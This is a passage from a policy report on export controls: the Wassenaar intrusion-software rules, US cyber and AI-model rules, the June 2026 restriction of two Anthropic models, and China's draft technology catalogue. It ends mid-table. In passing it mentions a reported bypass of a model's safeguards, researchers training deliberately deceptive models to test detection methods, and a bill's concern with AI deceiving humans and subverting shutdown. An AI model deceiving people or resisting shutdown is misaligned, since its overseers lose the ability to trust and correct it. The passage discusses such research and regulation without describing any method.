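Technology companies objected, and so did people who wanted spyware controlled. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. BIS estimated 58 minutes for each application, so 10,000 of them would take one employee about five years, and flaws would stay open to attack while applicants waited for an answer. Two law firms also described the proposal. Steptoe's *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule* called the burden potentially prohibitive, and ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* listed the narrower exceptions and strict licensing policy among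 the changes. Privacy International complained that the text lacked "strong and clear protections" for research, a criticism that is harder to dismiss as self-interest because the group had no products to export.

BIS received nearly 300 comments. In July 2015 it said it would rewrite the proposal, and it never finalized the original version. In March 2016 the Commerce Department announced that the United States would go back to Wassenaar and try to have the technology control removed.

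### The exclusions of 2017

The other members didn't agree to remove the control on technology, but in December 2017 they excluded two activities from it, "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response".

Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to people or organisations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability". Cyber incident response means exchanging "necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with such people or organisations to address it.

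Each exclusion depends on both the purpose of the disclosure and who receives it. A well-meaning researcher qualifies only if the information goes to someone whose job includes fixing the problem or organising the fix. Sending it to a manufacturer doesn't qualify if the aim is to sell the manufacturer a way into its competitors' products. Officials can check the recipient condition, since outsiders can usually identify a software company or a national emergency team.

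The exclusions apply to technology, not to tools. For tools, the members narrowed the entry by changing "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control" and by excluding software that only delivers ordinary updates. A penetration-testing product that commands intrusion software still matches the entry, even if every customer uses it for defence.

### The American rule of 2021

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a new rule on 21 October 2021. Its *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021) presents the rule as a measure against malicious cyber activities. The official abstract, in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security October 21, 2021* (2021), gives national security and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control. BIS later moved the start date from 19 January to 7 March 2022, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim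 Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*. The new date was more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision.

The rule includes the two exclusions and adds a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). A licence exception lets exporters send a controlled item without applying for a licence if they meet its conditions. ACE covers most destinations, but not embargoed countries such as Iran. It also excludes most government recipients in countries that raise security concerns, and private recipients in a narrower group that includes China and Russia.

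These limits have exceptions. A private recipient in China can still get controlled items if it is a "favorable treatment" user, a category that Mayer Brown (2021) lists as American subsidiaries, banks, insurers, and civil health and medical institutions. Vulnerability disclosure and incident response are also allowed. According to JD Supra, deemed exports to citizens of these countries are allowed as well, so a professor in California can generally discuss an exploit with a Chinese doctoral student. ACE isn't available if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the system owner's permission.

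The table compares the two American versions for information and tools that nobody has published.

| Transfer from the United States | 2015 proposal | Rule in force since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a flaw, to the German company that must fix it | Licence | No licence, as vulnerability disclosure |
| Exploit know-how, to a German researcher with no part in the repair | Licence | No licence, under ACE |
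| The same know-how, to a private researcher in China | Licence | Licence |
| Penetration-testing product, to a private bank in China | Licence | No licence, under ACE |
| The same product, to a Chinese government agency | Licence | Licence |
| Exploit know-how, to a German buyer known to break into phones without permission | Licence | Licence |

Purpose matters most in the first and last rows. The middle rows depend mainly on who receives the item and where.

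### How well the repair worked

Some evidence suggests that the original control deterred research. In September 2015 HP withdrew as sponsor of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the control. The contest was defensive in effect, because the organisers passed the flaws on to manufacturers. The same year, a student at Northumbria University in Britain left some exploits out of a published dissertation and gave the control as one reason, although it didn't cover published information. If the student misunderstood the control, the case shows that a rule can discourage people it doesn't cover.

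These anecdotes can't show how much research stopped, and it is even harder to show that the exclusions freed anyone to resume it. The Tokyo contest returned under a new sponsor in October 2016, more than a year before the members agreed on the exclusions. In the United States, the exclusions lifted no existing restriction, because the 2015 proposal never took effect. American researchers went from no specific control on intrusion software to a fairly mild one. The strongest argument for the exclusions is therefore that they removed the need to ask permission for obviously useful work, whether or not many people had been asking.

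Some still complained that the rule was complex. DLA Piper, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), called ACE "highly fact-specific" and thought this would limit it to a narrow subset of transactions. Morrison Foerster wrote in *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* that the rule "adds considerable complexity" for the wider security community. BIS issued questions and answers on 12 November 2021, three weeks after the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items*. Microsoft also objected to the limit on exports to people acting for governments, because companies often can't tell whether a researcher abroad is doing so. BIS kept that limit when it made the rule final in May 2022.

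Unlike a large company, a volunteer who finds a flaw probably can't pay lawyers to work through these conditions, and may decide not to share the flaw with anyone.

### Proposals to exempt AI safety research

Several proposals to restrict AI have tried to leave room for safety work. The best known is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and for research to concentrate meanwhile on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal".

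This property test has the same weakness as NIST's list because it includes accuracy and robustness. Only the threshold would have limited capability research, and the letter gave no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4.

By contrast, a California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from using a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It exempted uses "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, which would have let a company's researchers test a dangerous model before deciding what to do with it. The exemption also covered the training that made the model dangerous, so it did not separate safety from capability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

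The closest parallel to the Wassenaar exclusions concerns company policy rather than state controls. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Researchers would qualify by following the company's rules for reporting vulnerabilities, and universities or other independent bodies could help decide who gets access. The proposal gives capability researchers little to exploit because it protects looking for faults, not training a better model.

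Testing fits a purpose-based exemption because it produces a recognisable act, the report, and has a recipient who can act on it. Much other safety research has neither. If a team in Toronto invents a way to make models follow their operators' intentions and sends it to a developer in California, that developer is responsible for repairs but also wants a more capable product. An official can't tell from the recipient which purpose the method will serve. In computer security, a company that fixes a flaw doesn't usually get better at breaking into other people's machines by doing so.

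An export exemption could still cover part of AI safety research. A government might let anyone send the results of a test for dangerous capabilities to a developer or a public safety institute to help add safeguards. An exemption for alignment methods such as preference training would be much harder to write.

### A ban on traits that safety researchers study

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions no exemption for safety research.

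*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would pause the development of advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set rules. Most university experiments use far less computation, so the pause would not apply to them.

A second prohibition could affect safety researchers more. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the traits include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people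 so they can test which methods detect the deception. Read literally, the prohibition would make that model illegal to own. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

The sponsors expect someone to work on dangerous systems, since the department would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. That role might give the department grounds to authorise research on how to remove them, but it less clearly covers a university that wants to study deception before anyone has ordered its removal.

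There is good reason to be wary of a broad exemption here. The first trait in the bill is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably do the same for performance experiments, so a company allowed to build a system for alignment research would also have one for performance research. An exemption limited to small models, or to systems kept in approved laboratories, would avoid most of this problem because it wouldn't depend on what the company says its aims are.

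### The sample projects under the cyber rule and the bill

| Project | US rule on intrusion software | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Vision in rare conditions | Outside | Outside, unless the model is very large |
| Training on human preferences | Outside | Paused for models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations |
| Interpretability tool | Outside | Tool outside, but studying a deceptive model could mean possessing a banned system |
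| Test suite for dangerous abilities | Covered if it contains unpublished know-how for developing exploits | Suite outside, but a model that does well on it might not be |

The test suite shows how narrow the 2017 exclusions are. Suppose its tasks come with worked solutions for breaking into a power company's network. The team could tell the maker of the power company's software about the flaws, because that is vulnerability disclosure. Sending the whole suite to an AI developer is not, since the developer wants to measure its model and has no part in repairing the network. ACE should still cover the transfer if the developer is in Britain. The team would generally need a licence to send the suite to a private developer in China, even if that developer wanted it only to decide whether its model was safe to release.

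## US export controls on frontier models

In 2025 and 2026 the US government tried to extend export controls beyond intrusion software to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. BIS first listed the weights of very large models in a rule that it never enforced. The Commerce Department then restricted two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for all its customers. The BIS rule took no account of how safe a model was, but in Anthropic's case a new safety measure seems to have been a factor in whether foreigners could use the product.

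### What the 2025 rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the *AI Diffusion Rule* in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned computer chips, but it also added entry 4E091, for model weights, to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. The 10²⁶ threshold is ten times the European Union's for systemic risk, and China's draft export catalogue of October 2026 also uses 10²⁶.

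A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens would need about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. Hardly any university could pay for a training run of that size.

The threshold could rise above 10²⁶ operations, because BIS also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, presumably because a rival could download something at least as good. Developers who were unsure could ask BIS to confirm that their model was below the threshold.

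### Why the threshold took no account of safety

As with other threshold tests, both parts of this test concern capability, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests would need the same licence as one trained to comply. A carefully safeguarded closed model could even become exempt from the control because an open-weight model without any safeguards matched its benchmark scores.

Export controls can reasonably ignore safety training when the controlled item is a file of weights, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model and often remove its refusals with little computation. A model with safety training may therefore be nearly as useful to an attacker as one without it. This argument is much weaker for a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers, because the developer keeps control of the safeguards.

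BIS set conditions to protect model weights from theft. Some foreign facilities could store controlled weights only if they kept them on dedicated devices, vetted staff and limited how fast data could leave. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions. For a one-terabyte file, this covers any interface that can send about 63 kilobytes per second or more. Such a limit makes theft harder, but it would also hamper interpretability researchers, who often need to read large amounts of data from inside a model.

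### Did any exception cover safety testing?

The rule required a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world, with several exceptions. Organisations based in the United States or 18 partner countries, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, could generally receive the weights in those countries without applying. They could also keep them in many other countries if the facility met the security conditions. BIS would normally refuse a licence for recipients with headquarters outside the United States and the partner countries.

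Another exemption let companies from these countries give permanent regular employees who were foreign nationals access to controlled weights. It covered much of the safety staff at an American laboratory, but not every visiting student or outside researcher.

These exceptions depended on where an organisation was based, whom it employed and how securely it stored the weights, and none was for safety testing. Britain's AI Security Institute could probably have received weights because Britain was a partner country. A similar institute in Singapore would probably have been refused, even if it only wanted to check whether the model was dangerous.

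But many safety tests don't require the weights. BIS stated in its conditions for approved foreign data centres that access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model, was "not prohibited". A researcher in Singapore could therefore have run the sample test suite on a closed American model through an API. The weight control would have affected interpretability teams more, because they need to examine a model's internals.

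### Announced, but not completed, in May 2025

The government did not enforce the rule in 2025 and did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Some sources date the rescission earlier. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025.

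The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The web version of its press release used the word "announced" for the rescission, while the PDF used "initiated", according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. GAO found in May 2026 that the rule "remains legally in effect" until the department completes the steps needed to remove it. GAO also decided that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that the department had to submit to Congress.

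The position caused confusion. On 31 May 2026, BIS had to explain that the non-enforcement policy had not suspended older controls on chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad, Mondaq reported. In July, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) still described the formal rescission as pending.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published a new chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and confirms that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". Entry 4E091 was thus part of the regulations for 22 months, although no company ever had to comply with it.

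### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners who defend computer systems. Three days later, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models. This included giving foreign nationals access inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, which followed a report that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

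The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order creating a voluntary review of new models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence, and Anthropic suspends both models |
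| 26 June | The department lifts the requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations and some foreign staff |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

In the second letter, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that Anthropic and the approved organisations could let their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed under the licence requirement for four more days.

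Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on an improved safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards before the department lifted the controls.

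### How safeguards affected the export decision

The 2025 rule would have required the same treatment for the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the two share one underlying model. In June 2026, the department treated access to them differently. It accepted a limited list of recipients for Mythos 5, but Anthropic wanted to sell Fable 5 to the public, so protection depended on what that model would refuse to do.

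The improved classifier doesn't make Fable 5 better at mathematics or programming. Anthropic admits that it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which makes the product somewhat less useful. Under an effect test, the improvement would be one of the clearest examples of safety work, but it probably helped Anthropic regain permission to offer a very capable model abroad.

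But the classifier may not have been decisive. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If they had already thought so on 12 June, the quality of the safeguards can't fully explain the order. Anthropic made other commitments, including earlier government access to new models and computing power for government research. Bove (2026) described the result as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

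Neither side has set out a standard for how good a safeguard must be. In a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), four House members from both parties asked what criteria would end the licence requirement and whether the department had evaluated all models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard.

Anthropic and several other companies have begun to draft a scale for rating safeguard failures. It would score how far a failure takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs and how easily others could find the method. The first criterion resembles the 2025 rule's comparison with the best published model, because both depend on what rivals or attackers can already get elsewhere. A dangerous answer would be rated less serious if other models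 already gave it.

### Effects on safety researchers

The order covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, including those working in the United States. The 2025 rule had largely exempted such employees. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. He thought it would also make it very hard for American companies to recruit foreign AI researchers in the longer term.

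The second letter removed this obstacle for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, so foreign staff could then presumably study most of what they needed. Anthropic built the new classifier during the restrictions, so the order did not stop all safety work, but the company hasn't said how much longer the classifier took to build without some of its staff.

The suspension also affected outside testers. The British AI Security Institute was among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). During the suspension, Anthropic would have needed a licence before the institute's non-American staff could continue testing. American testers didn't need a licence, but they lost ordinary access too.

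The strongest evidence of disruption comes from defensive security. Mythos 5 was a tool for finding and repairing software faults, and Axios reported that its removal had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (eWeek, 2026) reports that dozens of cybersecurity leaders questioned the government's concerns. These accounts don't show how many safety projects stopped or how much harm the delay caused.

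The episode also brought more resources to safety research. Anthropic promised dedicated teams for joint work with the government and a programme through which outside researchers could report weaknesses in Fable 5. However, a company has reason to share fewer such reports if it expects them to lead to a worldwide shutdown. Unlike the intrusion software rule, the June order had no exemption for vulnerability disclosure.

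### Is access to a model an export?

The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the model's weights, dangerous information in its answers, or any use of the running model.

The legal case for export controls is clearest for the model's weights. Giving them to a foreign national, even inside the United States, could plausibly count as a release of technology. But a customer in Canada who sends Fable 5 a question never receives the weights, so on this theory the government could restrict foreign employees who work with them but not ordinary users. The restriction on those employees therefore had the firmest legal basis of any part of the order, but was also the most likely to obstruct safety research inside the company.

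A model's answers could count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use another controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter didn't name any such item. The department restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers. Rozenshtein thought the department could defend a ban on all foreign use only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic disputed that they were.

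Under the broadest theory, any foreign use of the model is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues against this theory because a user sees only the model's answer, not its weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to technology was not a release. The essay also compares a model's answers to object code, which the deemed export rules exclude even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

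The department might reply that AI answers reveal more than ordinary software does, because a rival can train its own model on large numbers of them. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this practice, called distillation. The argument has some merit, but it would justify limits on bulk use better than it would justify a ban on a single question.

BIS's earlier practice also weakens the department's case. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although they sometimes legislate to confirm a power that an agency already has.

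The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could also have relied on the exclusion for published software. That seems less convincing, because the exclusion normally requires that people be free to share the software further. Many people could use Fable 5, but they couldn't download the model or pass it on.

### The legal authority and its defence

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS does this in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment.

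BIS had used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said that using a letter was not new, but that this one's breadth was unprecedented. The letter turned a rule about the intelligence services of a few countries into a restriction on every foreign national, wherever they lived. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence, but knew of no precedent for a licence requirement that covered everyone.

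Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the order was based on a phone call from a company and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He also said that "is informed" letters did not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments.

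That last point answers only part of the legislators' objection. They had asked whether the department followed the process that the 2018 act requires, including public notice, before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler's answer was about the procedure for letters. If the department also relied on the act, as the letter indicates, the act's separate requirements may still have applied.

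No court ruled on the order. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No ruling therefore prevents the government from sending a similar letter to another company.

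### Review before release, and the rule of November 2026

Under the president's order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before release, and officials then check them for security risks. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no licence requirement. Officials were to develop benchmarks for identifying these models, so classification would depend more on measured abilities than on computation. CBS News reported that the White House has since withheld the detailed framework.

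The review is less voluntary in practice than on paper. Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they didn't follow the order's process. On 26 June, the day of the partial lifting, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, although no export licence was required.

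Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the June order divided the testing among several national security bodies, including the National Security Agency, so CAISI is not solely responsible for it. This may bring in more expertise on cyberattacks, but it could also make officials less likely to examine problems with no obvious link to national security, such as an assistant that misleads ordinary users.

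The new chip rule, in force since 19 November, covers remote use of computers but not of models. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computation to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS wants to stop those companies from training advanced models on rented American chips. The licence requirement applies to shipments of the chips, so BIS does not have to decide whether remote access is an export.

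BIS made a use-based exemption for the systems that recommend products in online shops and posts on social media, because it considers them less of a threat. The rule's summary includes no equivalent for safety research, although a Chinese university studying deception in models may need the same chips as a company training a new model. The licence requirement concerns companies, so how it applies to a university could depend on who supplies the computing.

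BIS also did not replace entry 4E091. Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau could publish technical limits for dangerous models under 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. Every developer would then at least know which abilities require a licence, whereas only the recipient of a private letter learns what it says.

### The four sample projects in 2025 and under current law

The middle column covers only work that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 before the partial lifting.

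| Project | 2025 rule, never enforced | 12 June 2026 letter | Law since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision in rare conditions | Outside, as the model is small | Outside | No entry for AI model weights |
| Training on human preferences | Licence for a large closed model's weights, unless an exception applied | Licence for foreign staff to use the models | No specific entry for the weights; BIS could still send a letter |
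| Interpretability tool | Tool outside; weights as above | Licence for foreign researchers to use the models | As above |
| Test suite for dangerous abilities | Suite outside; API testing allowed | Licence for foreign testers to use the models | Suite covered if it contains unpublished exploit know-how; API testing normally free |

Under current law, unpublished weights are probably EAR99 items in most cases. They usually need no licence, but export law still applies to closed models despite the deletion of 4E091.

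The exclusions for published and fundamental research apply in both periods, but they help some projects more than others. The camera team can publish everything, including its weights. A team that publishes a new method for training on human preferences keeps that method outside the regulations, even if a company uses it to make a very large closed model. Publishing the method doesn't make the company's private weights published information.

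If the interpretability team studies such a model, its paper can qualify as fundamental research, but the weights that the company provides do not. Under the 2025 rule, a foreign student on the team could have needed a licence to handle the weights, even though anyone could read the results. The student would not have needed a licence for an open-weight model.

Neither exclusion helps the test suite's team if they keep the tasks secret. The suite could also become more important to export policy than the other projects. If officials classify models by measured abilities, a model that scores high on such tests may need a licence even if it falls below the old computation threshold.

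## China's draft export catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed requiring a licence to transfer abroad the core technology of any AI model among the world's ten best. It also proposed restricting very large models, advanced agents and the design of AI chips. The draft's thresholds are based on ability and size, much like those American officials have tried to set, and it does not treat models with safeguards more leniently. Some of the thresholds could also cover safety work that makes a system more reliable.

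### How the catalogue works

The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export dates from 2001. Chinese law bans the export of prohibited technologies, requires a licence to export restricted ones, and lets anyone export the rest, as KPMG's *China Tax Alert* (2023) explains. The catalogue covers know-how, designs and intellectual property, but generally not the products made with them. A Chinese firm can therefore sell finished chips abroad even if it needs a licence to sell the design.

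China's export catalogue had 134 entries after a December 2023 revision, 24 prohibited and 110 restricted, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalogue of technologies subject to export bans, restrictions* (2023). The government revised it again in July 2025. In Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

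The final list may differ from the draft. In December 2022 the commerce ministry proposed seven additions and a total of 139 entries. The version it adopted almost a year later had only four additions.

### The AI entries

The commerce ministry divides the AI technologies into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The table lists chip design in its own row and the two entries on software attacks with information processing. *Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes several entries with their codes, and *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) gives more of the figures.

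| Group | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service; core technology of models that pass a size or rank test |
| Agents | High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other high-performing agents |
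| Chip design | None | AI processors, flash memory and working memory above certain technical levels |
| Computing clusters | None | Connections, fault tolerance and scheduling for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Information processing and software attacks | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities; voiceprint recognition |

None of these entries mentions AI safety, alignment, interpretability or content filtering. The closest is AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, which is defensive work if the person who finds a flaw wants it fixed. The entry describes a technique, so it covers both defenders' and attackers' tools.

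Whether exporting an agent requires a licence or is banned depends on the agent's intended use. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, presents this as the rule's logic, with the strictness of government control depending on where a technology is used and for whom. The British rule on company takeovers also depends on what the AI is for. Neither rule considers whether the developer is trying to make the system safer.

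The data entries apply regardless of a model's abilities. According to the same commentary, a model trained on sensitive national data would face export limits whatever its size. A small model with excellent safeguards could therefore need a licence because of its training data.

### Three tests for a restricted model

The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model passes any one of three tests:

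- **Computation:** training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the American rule of January 2025.
- **Size:** the model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Rank:** its capability is at a "globally leading" level, which a note in the annex defines as the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

A model can meet one of the tests for computation and size without meeting the other. By the usual estimate of 6 × N × D, a model with 2 trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens. With less data, it meets only the size test. Many of the largest models also use just a fraction of their parameters for each token, which lowers the computation further. A smaller model trained on more data, like the 500-billion-parameter example for the American rule, meets only the computation test.

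A model's status under the rank test can change when its rivals improve. Suppose a model is below both fixed thresholds but ranks eighth in the world in March, so its developer needs a licence to export it. By June, three competitors have released better models and it ranks eleventh. The developer may now export it without a licence, although the model is unchanged and can help an attacker as much as before.

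The rank test can be defended on safety grounds, since withholding the eleventh-best model protects few people if attackers can get a better one. But that argument holds only if the ten better models are available to them, and a closed American model with good safeguards is a poor substitute for weights that an attacker can retrain. The test is easier to justify as a way to protect a commercial or strategic lead, which also fits the commerce ministry's promise to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

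The American rule also compared models with one another, but only to exempt those that an open-weight model matched. In the Chinese draft, a model's rank can add it to the restricted class but cannot remove it. A model with 2 trillion parameters would therefore stay restricted even if it fell to fiftieth place, until officials changed the threshold.

Preference training could directly affect a model's rank, because some popular rankings depend on users' votes and training a model on people's choices tends to win votes. A developer who used this method to make a model more honest and helpful might move it from twelfth place to ninth, and then need permission to export it. Extra refusals might lower the model's rank if users disliked them.

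### When a more reliable agent needs a licence

The thresholds for agents are more detailed. According to 荣, an agent technology is restricted if it meets all the figures in any one of these rows:

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80% accuracy in dividing up the task; at least 90% of subtasks succeed |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents working at once | At most twice the time of a single agent; at least 85% consistency |
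| Use of tools | At least 200 outside tools | The right tool at least 90% of the time; at least 90% success when combining three or more |

A separate entry covers systems that make very fast decisions in changing conditions and beat 90% of people in standard games. 荣 links the entry to military technology but notes that it could also affect the decision software in Chinese companies' game-playing AI.

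Several of these figures measure reliability, which NIST counts as part of trustworthiness. For example, an agent that plans 20 subtasks, divides up the work accurately enough, and completes 88% of the subtasks is below the planning threshold. If a safety team finds out why it fails and raises its success rate to 91%, the improved version needs a licence. In its call on AI agents, the European Commission offers funding for much the same improvement.

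The threshold isn't especially high, either. If each of 20 subtasks independently succeeds 90% of the time, the agent completes all 20 only about 12% of the time. An engineer would have to go well beyond the point where the restriction begins to make such an agent reliable.

### Safety research on restricted models

The term "core technology" in the entry on large models presumably covers more than the finished weights. It would ordinarily include the model's architecture, its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the know-how for training it well. Safety researchers need all three to answer some of their questions. For example, a researcher might compare 50 checkpoints from the same training run to find out when a model begins to deceive people. A Chinese company that sent those checkpoints to a laboratory in London would be transferring its model's core technology,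 whatever the laboratory planned to do with them.

An unpublished recipe for preference training might specify which data to use, in what order, and how strongly to correct the model. If the recipe is for a restricted model, an official would have good reason to treat it as know-how for optimising training.

Much foreign testing of restricted Chinese models would not need a Chinese export licence, because the commerce ministry distinguishes transferring a technology from offering a service. The ministry told reporters that the controls on large models would not cover lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, or access through an API, an app or a website. The American letter of June 2026, by contrast, required a licence for such access.

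Installing a restricted model on a foreign organisation's servers counts as an export. A company that uses its own cloud servers abroad can qualify for automatic licensing, since the ministry regards this as easier to control. The distinction matters more to interpretability researchers than to testers, as under the American rule of 2025.

### What publication protects

The draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. This is a large exclusion in practice, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. 荣 gives four examples:

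| Model | Test it passes | Weights | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
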